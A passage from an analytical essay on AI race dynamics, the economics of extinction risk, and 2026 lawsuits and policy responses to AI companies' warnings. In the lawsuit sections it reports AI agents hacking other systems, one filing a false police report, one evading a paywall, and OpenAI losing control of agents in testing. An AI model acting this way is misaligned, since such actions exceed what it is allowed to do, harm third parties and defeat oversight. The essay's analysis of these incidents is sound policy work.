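A higher μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners, which makes the race safer. At μ = 2, the model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
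|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that, in their model, the risk of disaster rises when teams know each other's capabilities. The leading team's safety level then equals its lead divided by e, the enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1. A leading team with a rival close behind therefore takes few precautions. Companies that publish their scores on the same benchmarks come close to having this knowledge of each other.

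The simplified model assumes one race with one winner, precautions that always slow a team down, and no government intervention, so its percentages aren't forecasts. But it does weaken the common argument that leaders who race are hypocrites. Bengio writes that the chief executives' actions are "not the actions of leaders who truly believe they have a choice". In the model, every team knows exactly how dangerous its AI is and wants to avoid a disaster, but the teams still cut safety, so racing is weak evidence that a leader is lying about the risk.

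It doesn't excuse the leaders either, because they can change the conditions. Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, building trust and agreeing on limits. Amodei's call for companies to slow down together is one such proposal. But according to Mowshowitz, the only step Anthropic will take alone to pace itself is letting in outside evaluators, which is how a team in the model would behave.

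### Authoritarian states

Amodei writes that stopping AI development is neither possible nor desirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wants the United States to work with China on safety but still restrict China's access to advanced chips.

This argument is strong if whoever builds the most powerful AI will control it, because a dictatorship with a large lead could use it against everyone else. It is much weaker if the main danger is that nobody will control it, because a superintelligence that escapes from a laboratory in California is no safer than one that escapes in Beijing. Bengio thinks loss of control is the more pressing danger, and that neither the United States nor China is ready to build AI safely. He compares the present with 1946, when the United States offered to put atomic weapons under international control and the plan collapsed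 within a year because neither side would leave the race first. The comparison supports his sense of urgency, but also Amodei's doubt that a pause is possible.

### The race to the top

Amodei's main defense of Anthropic is what he calls a "Race to the Top". The idea is that Anthropic shows careful practices are possible, and competition for staff, customers and good publicity then leads other companies to adopt them. This is different from trying to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI.

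For example, he says that when a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to explain that to the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. Rivals can also copy published safety research. He concludes that the industry could be safer with Anthropic in it than without.

He also admits that being ahead gives a company more influence but speeds up everyone else. Whether Anthropic has reduced the total risk depends on which effect is larger, and nobody can observe what would have happened if it had never been founded.

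A recent case supports him. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Amodei says a White House accord has since recommended similar steps for the whole industry. Karpf expects little from such evaluators unless the law requires them. He argues that if they earn a fifth of what the staff around them earn, many will apply for jobs at Anthropic, and he compares the arrangement to Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

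Benton objects more broadly that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety because falling behind would hurt it too much. Good practices should spread easily when they take little time or money, or help with recruiting. The real test is whether rivals would copy a practice that delayed a company by six months, and under the race model they probably wouldn't.

Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The company has dropped its formal pledge, so whether it stops now depends on the judgment of people who would lose a great deal by stopping.

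### Bengio's call to leave

On October 8, 2026, Bengio published an open letter to researchers at the frontier companies, asking those who put safety first to leave. He argues that safety work inside these companies isn't slowing the race enough, because it can conflict with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He quotes Coxon's description of colleagues who had accepted that the race would happen and just tried to make their own part of it as safe as possible.

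One objection is that the companies would carry on with less careful people. Bengio partly agrees, because insiders have far more information and resources than anyone outside. If one safety researcher leaves and an equally good one takes the job, little changes. If hundreds left together, the company might have to slow down, but it might also release its next model with fewer people checking it. The letter is therefore more convincing when applied to people who improve models' capabilities than to people who test models.

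Bengio has a stake in this too. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and tells readers it needs "people like you". Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work. Benton is leaving for METR instead.

### How much risk would the benefits justify?

Amodei trained as a biologist and says he came to AI because he thought it would speed up the search for cures. A big enough benefit could justify some risk of extinction, and the Stanford economist Charles Jones has calculated how much. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), he imagines an AI that makes incomes grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance each year of killing everyone, and asks how long people should run it.

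Whether to run the AI for another year depends on what a year of life is worth. In the United States, it is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. Running the AI for another year raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of losing everything, so it is worth doing while a year of life is worth less than ten times annual consumption (10% ÷ 1%). As people get richer, life becomes more valuable compared with extra goods, and at some point they should stop running the AI.

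How soon they reach that point depends on how fast the value of extra income falls, which Jones measures with a number called γ (gamma). At γ = 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being. At γ = 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

- At γ = 1, people should run the AI for 40 years, until they are 55 times richer. The chance of extinction over that time is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three.
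- At γ = 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer. The total risk is about 4%.

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they shouldn't start at all, whichever value is right.

Jones also considers a single gamble, in which AI either kills everyone at once or raises growth permanently from 2% to 10% a year. These are the largest risks worth taking:

| γ | Faster growth only | Infinite income immediately | Faster growth, and half the death rate |
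|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

At γ = 2 or 3, even infinite wealth wouldn't justify a 10% chance of extinction, because there is a limit to how much money can improve someone's life. Longer life might justify a risk that large. Halving the death rate would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years in the model, and it makes no difference to a person whether they die of cancer or because of AI. Hubinger's figure of over 10% would therefore be far too high a risk to take for growth, but possibly an acceptable one for a medical revolution. Amodei's emphasis on curing disease is the version of the argument that depends least on the value of extra wealth.

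The model also implies that poorer people should be more willing to gamble for growth, since extra income helps them more, but the people making the decision are among the richest in the world. Jones wonders in a 2025 presentation whether entrepreneurs are just "not very risk averse".

Several of the assumptions favor developing AI. For example, Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, and notes that many would disagree. Caring more about future generations can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI brings medical gains. Without them, the acceptable risk falls, to 0.9% in one case with γ = 3 and infinite income. With them, it rises to 91%, because longer lives also mean a larger population and the model adds up everyone's welfare. Few people would accept a risk that high, which is a reason to distrust the model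 at such extremes.

The model also allows only a choice between this AI now and no AI at all. Suppose that waiting ten years would cut the risk of extinction from 20% to 10%. By Jones's figures, people would face an extra half a percentage point of mortality each year while they waited, or about 5% over the decade, plus some lost growth. The 10-point fall in extinction risk would be twice the added mortality. *‘The AI Dilemma’*, an extension of Jones's paper for effective altruists, adds the option of a pause, and a correction in August 2025 showed that pausing is the best choice in some cases the original calculation had missed.

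Spending money on safety is another option. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) finds that spending at least 1% of national income a year on reducing the risk is justified in most of the scenarios considered, even if future generations are given no weight. So large benefits can be a good reason to build AI eventually, but they don't by themselves justify building it at the speed driven by competition.

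## What do the acknowledgements change in law and policy?

The leaders' warnings make it easier to prove in court that AI companies knew about certain dangers. They don't prove that a particular model is defective or caused a particular injury. The most ambitious attempt to use them is a November 2026 lawsuit in which four nonprofits ask a California judge to stop five companies from developing new frontier models. Outside the courts, the warnings have led to several proposals and one signed agreement, but not yet to a federal law that makes a company slow down.

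### What a warning helps to prove

To win a negligence case against an AI company, a victim has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm and that this failure caused the injury. The company will struggle to argue that a danger was unforeseeable if its chief executive has described it in public for years.

The same applies when a criminal misuses a product. Courts now tend to excuse the manufacturer if it couldn't have foreseen the misuse. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that many AI companies acknowledge that serious misuse is possible, which weakens that excuse. But they also call foreseeability a "nebulous and pliable" idea. Courts sometimes declare an injury unforeseeable because they think liability would be unfair, and some have protected gun manufacturers from lawsuits over misuse that was easy to predict. Judges have also limited liability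 for very large harms, so the victims of a catastrophe might do worse in court than the victims of an ordinary accident.

Knowledge matters even more for punitive damages, because recklessness means knowing about a serious risk and going ahead anyway. California's Civil Code requires clear and convincing evidence of oppression, fraud or malice, and malice can include "conscious disregard" for other people's safety. If the defendant is a company, an officer, director or managing agent must have been responsible. A statement by Amodei or Altman is therefore more useful to a plaintiff than one by Hubinger, who leads a research team and wasn't speaking for Anthropic.

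Knowledge of a danger is most damaging to a company in court when it is specific. In 1978, a California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages against Ford over a fire in a Pinto, and the judge cut the award to $3.5 million. Ford's own crash tests had shown that the car's fuel tank was vulnerable, and Ford knew how to fix it. The statement that AI could kill everyone is much less specific, since it doesn't identify what will fail or how to fix it.

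A rule that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947 shows why this matters. A company is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent on average. Suppose better isolation for a hacking test costs $200,000 and cuts the chance of a $50 million break-in from 2% to 0.5%. It prevents

(0.02 − 0.005) × $50 million = $750,000

of harm on average, so skipping it is negligent. Amodei's 25% can't supply either of the probabilities in this calculation, because it covers every way that AI might go badly for the world. A plaintiff would need the company's test records instead.

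| What the plaintiff has to show | How much a leader's warning helps |
|---|---|
| The harm was foreseeable | A lot, if the warning described that kind of harm |
| The company knew and went ahead anyway | Somewhat, if the speaker helps run the company |
| The company took too little care | A little |
| The model was defective | Hardly at all |
| The model caused the injury | Not at all |

Causation may be the hardest of these to prove. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of someone whose bank login is stolen with the help of AI. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, or whose AI it was.

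### The nonprofits' lawsuit

On November 12, 2026, the nonprofits Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* quotes the companies' warnings and adds, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." This is unusual, because plaintiffs in lawsuits over dangerous products normally accuse a company of hiding the danger.

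California's Unfair Competition Law bans business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. Its "unlawful" part borrows from other laws, so a practice that breaks one of them can break this one too. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

- letting AI build better AI in a repeating cycle
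- trying to create AGI or superintelligence
- putting advanced models into use when they could cause a catastrophe
- putting models into use that break into other people's computers
- putting models into use that their developers may be unable to contain.

The claim about hacking has the clearest basis, because breaking into computers is already a crime. But California's computer crime law generally requires someone to act knowingly, and the companies can reply that nobody told the agents to attack. No California law bans building superintelligence, so the plaintiffs need a broader legal theory to challenge that.

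One legal argument is that the companies are creating a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with the health, comfort or property of a whole community. A polluting factory is the traditional example. Courts have sometimes applied the idea to products, and in those cases it has mattered what the companies knew. In 2017, a California appeals court held three companies responsible for lead paint in old houses because they had promoted it for indoor use while knowing it was hazardous. But local governments brought that case, and it concerned paint that was already in the houses. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court refused to extend nuisance law to a company's opioid sales.

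To show present harm, the plaintiffs rely on the attack on Hugging Face and later incidents. They allege, for example, that one AI agent sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and that another got around a paywall to reach Georgia's vote count data. They cite news reports for each allegation.

### How the plaintiffs use executives' words

The plaintiffs write that the companies put "terrifying and intolerably high odds" on extreme devastation, including the death of every human being. This goes further than the quotations they rely on, since none of the chief executives they quote gave odds of extinction. Amodei gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". The plaintiffs add that this threat includes a large biological attack, but their source is a news report from July 2023, more than two years before he gave the figure.

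They also say that Altman "announced" in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, though they quote the rest of his half-joking remark. They cite much less from Meta. Mark Zuckerberg has acknowledged "many important concerns", including making sure that humanity keeps control of superintelligence.

A judge could accept every quotation and still rule for the companies. The statements are good evidence that executives took the danger seriously, but weak evidence of how large it is, because we can learn little about the risk from a leader's sincerity. The plaintiffs will need experts to show the size of the danger.

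### Why they want an order and not money

The plaintiffs want the judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). They are asking for this kind of order, called an injunction, partly because the Unfair Competition Law allows a private plaintiff to get an injunction or the return of money that the company took, but not damages.

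An injunction also suits extinction risk better than damages do, because a court can grant it before the harm occurs. In that respect it resembles a licensing rule, except that a judge imposes it instead of a legislature.

But the judge would have to decide that the future harm is likely enough to justify a very costly order, then write it clearly enough for the companies to obey. A ban on "new AI models" could cover a harmless system that sorts photographs. A limit based on computing power would be clearer, but a court would struggle to keep it up to date. The order would also bind only the companies in the case, so Chinese developers could continue.

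### Likely defenses

No court had ruled and no defendant had responded by November 13, according to Bot Mutiny. Defendants in California usually have 30 days to respond after they receive the lawsuit, so the first deadlines fall in mid-December. Lawyers were already skeptical of the general idea, according to the Law360 headline "Sue To Stop AI Armageddon? Not So Fast, Attys Say".

The companies will probably first argue that these plaintiffs have no right to sue. Since 2004, this law has required private plaintiffs to have lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threats from AI. A 2023 California Supreme Court decision gives that argument some support. It let a medical association sue the insurer Aetna on a similar basis, as long as the association had spent the resources on responding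 to the practice and not on the lawsuit itself.

A second defense is that the legislature has already dealt with the question. California courts won't use the Unfair Competition Law to forbid something that another law clearly permits. SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, which suggests that the legislature expected them to keep building frontier models. The plaintiffs can answer that regulating an activity doesn't mean approving everything done in the course of it, and SB 53 doesn't permit hacking.

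The companies can also argue that extinction is too speculative for a court to act on, and that elected officials should decide whether a whole industry stops. Their leaders' warnings make the first argument harder to make, although saying that extinction is possible is different from saying that it is likely. The second argument seems stronger. A judge hearing evidence about five companies can't easily weigh new medicines, jobs and competition with China against a probability that experts put anywhere from under 0.01% to 99.9%. A court therefore seems unlikely to order a complete halt. A narrower order, such as one requiring secure test environments, would be much easier to defend.

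### California's case against OpenAI

A few days later, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the same law and also alleges a nuisance, but it uses OpenAI's warnings more precisely, because the warnings it cites were about the same kind of harm. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and says OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

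Bonta also alleges that OpenAI promised customers and the public that it tested its models in secure environments with robust monitoring, when its safeguards were inadequate. If that is right, the warnings and the reassurances are more damaging together than either is alone, because they show that OpenAI knew of the danger and may have misled people about its efforts to prevent it. Bonta says OpenAI has admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but has refused to provide full details.

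A public prosecutor can ask for civil penalties of up to $2,500 for each violation. The maximum total would be $200,000 if a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, or $2.5 billion if it counted each of a million misled customers. The injunction probably matters more to OpenAI than a $200,000 penalty.

The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) describes the case as one about people who have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from OpenAI's experiments. An economist would call that cost an externality, and a court can measure it because the people who bore it are still alive.

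Other states want orders about future models too. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Florida, which sued OpenAI in June over harm to children, asked a judge in September to bar it from developing new models without outside oversight. That request was still pending in mid-November. Eight more states sued in October, seeking to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving AI unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. Samuel Marks of Anthropic has said that researchers have no reliable way to align AI systems, so such an order, read strictly, would amount to a ban. OpenAI replied to Florida that safety rules should apply to the whole industry, not one company.

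### Why companies tell investors about extinction

Securities law pressures companies to discuss these dangers even when their lawyers would prefer silence. A company that sells shares to the public has to describe the main risks of the investment. If its registration statement misstates or leaves out an important fact, buyers who lose money can sue, and they usually don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them.

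An unlikely event can be important enough to disclose. In a 1988 case, *Basic v. Levinson*, the US Supreme Court said that the importance of an uncertain event depends on its probability and its size. A 0.1% chance of losing a $1 trillion company is an expected loss of $1 billion, which most investors would want to know about. Omitting a warning can cost a company far more than adding one, which helps explain why Anthropic's registration statement has more than 90 pages of risk disclosures, as Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* notes.

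A vague warning to investors may not be enough once something has gone wrong. The federal appeals court that covers California has let investors sue Alphabet and Facebook over disclosures that described a data problem as only a possibility when it had already happened. Anthropic therefore had a strong legal reason to disclose that its models had broken into real systems.

These duties protect investors, though, not the public. They require a company to describe a danger but not to reduce it. They also fall most heavily on companies that are selling shares. Altman said in September that OpenAI would delay its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Until OpenAI files for a share sale, it doesn't have to publish a prospectus like Anthropic's.

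### Will lawsuits make insiders keep quiet?

Anthropic amended its prospectus on November 10, and two days later the nonprofits quoted its warning about insurance in their lawsuit. An executive who sees this might decide to say as little as possible. Staff could be more easily frightened, since they have less power and no legal team. If insiders stopped talking, the public would lose one of its few sources of information about unreleased models.

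The worry is reasonable, but silence would protect companies less than it seems to. Meta's leaders have said far less about extinction than Anthropic's have, and the nonprofits sued Meta anyway. Plaintiffs can also demand internal emails and test results, and a company that hides a danger it knows about is usually in a worse position than one that admits it. For decades, American tobacco companies publicly denied dangers that their own scientists had described in private, and the internal documents later did them enormous damage in court.

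Companies could respond by writing less down, or by not running tests that would reveal a problem. That would be harder to detect and more dangerous than a chief executive staying quiet about the risks. A court can discourage it by treating the failure to test as careless in itself.

Lawmakers could also directly protect useful disclosures about risk. American courts generally don't let a plaintiff use repairs made after an accident as proof of carelessness, since otherwise companies might put off the repairs. A similar rule could stop plaintiffs from using a published safety report to prove fault, while still letting them use the underlying facts. It would have to be narrow, because a broad rule would let a company escape responsibility by disclosing its failures before anyone sued. SB 53 already protects some employees who report serious dangers to the authorities, but it wasn't written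 for people who post their risk estimates on X.

### The letter and the antitrust lawsuit

The leaders' proposals differ a great deal in how much they would require.

| Measure | Date in 2026 | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | July 28 | Nothing |
| Amodei's first plan | September | Outside evaluators at Anthropic, by its own promise |
| White House Accord | September 29 | Controls and audits, but only as a voluntary commitment |
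| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | September | Nothing unless Congress passes it |
| Amodei's second plan | November | Nothing until someone turns it into law |

SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports that the July letter had 1,134 signatories, including Amodei, all from companies building frontier models. They asked governments to support a worldwide effort to slow automated AI development and described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", but did not promise to slow down themselves.

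Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on September 18, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down. Claims Journal's *Lawsuit* (2026) reports that their main evidence is that Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed with Amodei's call for a slowdown on September 12, the day he published it. The subscribers say that slower progress would give them less for their money.

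They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for rules, only to rivals agreeing among themselves to slow down. The same ordinary principle of antitrust law would forbid four airlines from agreeing to run fewer flights. But it still leaves companies with the option that competition makes hardest, which is slowing down alone. In the race model described earlier, a team that does this usually loses.

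Four executives who each say in public that slower AI development would be better haven't necessarily made an agreement, and a court would want evidence that they had committed to something. Amodei had foreseen the antitrust problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering some safety conversations. Altman answered that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an antitrust exemption, because they could use it to stifle competition.

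One group of plaintiffs wants a court to make the companies stop, and another wants a court to prevent them from agreeing to slow down. A law that set the same limits for everyone would deal with both complaints.

### Amodei's plans

In September, Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside every frontier company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination between governments, including China's. Anthropic committed only to the first. The evaluators would check whether a company was keeping its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, which slightly overstates their power, since bank supervisors have state authority and banks can't dismiss them.

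In November, Amodei outlined legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. The government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The legislation would bind companies in a way that nothing they have signed does. But at 90 days a step, a company could go through four such models in a year. Whether that is slow enough depends on how long it takes to find a flaw, which nobody knows for models that don't exist yet.

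According to Axios, David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic would use the law against its competitors. People who want AI development to stop object that the plan is too weak because Amodei rejects a pause.

### The White House Accord

Trump dismissed the September calls for regulation, saying strong rules would drive the companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Ten days later, he hosted the companies' leaders at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the resulting two-page document, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29.

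It calls for four layers of protection at each company that trains frontier models. The first is a set of internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment and keep the models from hacking other systems. An internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor checks them again, and an independent committee of the board oversees the other three layers. The controls apply during training as well as after release, which matters because the July attack happened in a test of a model that OpenAI never meant to sell.

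The Accord creates no new legal requirements and sets no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were now "accepting responsibility", as Basu reports. The nonprofits object to the whole approach and argue in their lawsuit that no other industry with products this dangerous gets to regulate itself.

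A voluntary promise can still have some legal force. If a company tells the public that it has independent audits when it doesn't, a prosecutor can accuse it of misleading people. Bonta alleges much the same about OpenAI's promises of secure testing. This works only if the promise is specific enough to be proved true or false, such as "an outside auditor checks our monitoring." A claim like "we take safety seriously" is very hard to disprove.

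Jensen Huang and Mark Zuckerberg, who have both played down the danger from AI, signed a document about monitoring the alignment of their models. They may have changed their minds since the summer, or they may have seen signing as an easy way to avoid stricter rules.

### The proposed ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Of all the measures here, it is the most literal response to the warnings, since a ban is the obvious response if a technology might kill everyone and nobody can be held liable for that.

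Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected in November that the bill would criminalize today's AI. Any such ban faces this difficulty, because a law that applies only once a system is superintelligent comes too late. The law has to draw the line earlier, and an earlier line bans more systems that are useful and fairly harmless. Amodei's worry about authoritarian states also applies, since an American ban wouldn't stop them without a treaty.

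Casar has since called a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, a priority for the next Congress. Recursive self-improvement would be easier to define than superintelligence, but still not easy, because AI already writes much of the code at the leading companies and lawmakers would have to say how much human involvement is enough.

Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections, which improves the chances of some federal law on AI. The Sanders and Casar bill will expire when the new Congress begins in January 2027 unless it passes first, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. Trump could veto whatever passes, and an override takes two-thirds of both chambers, so a ban would need many Republican votes.
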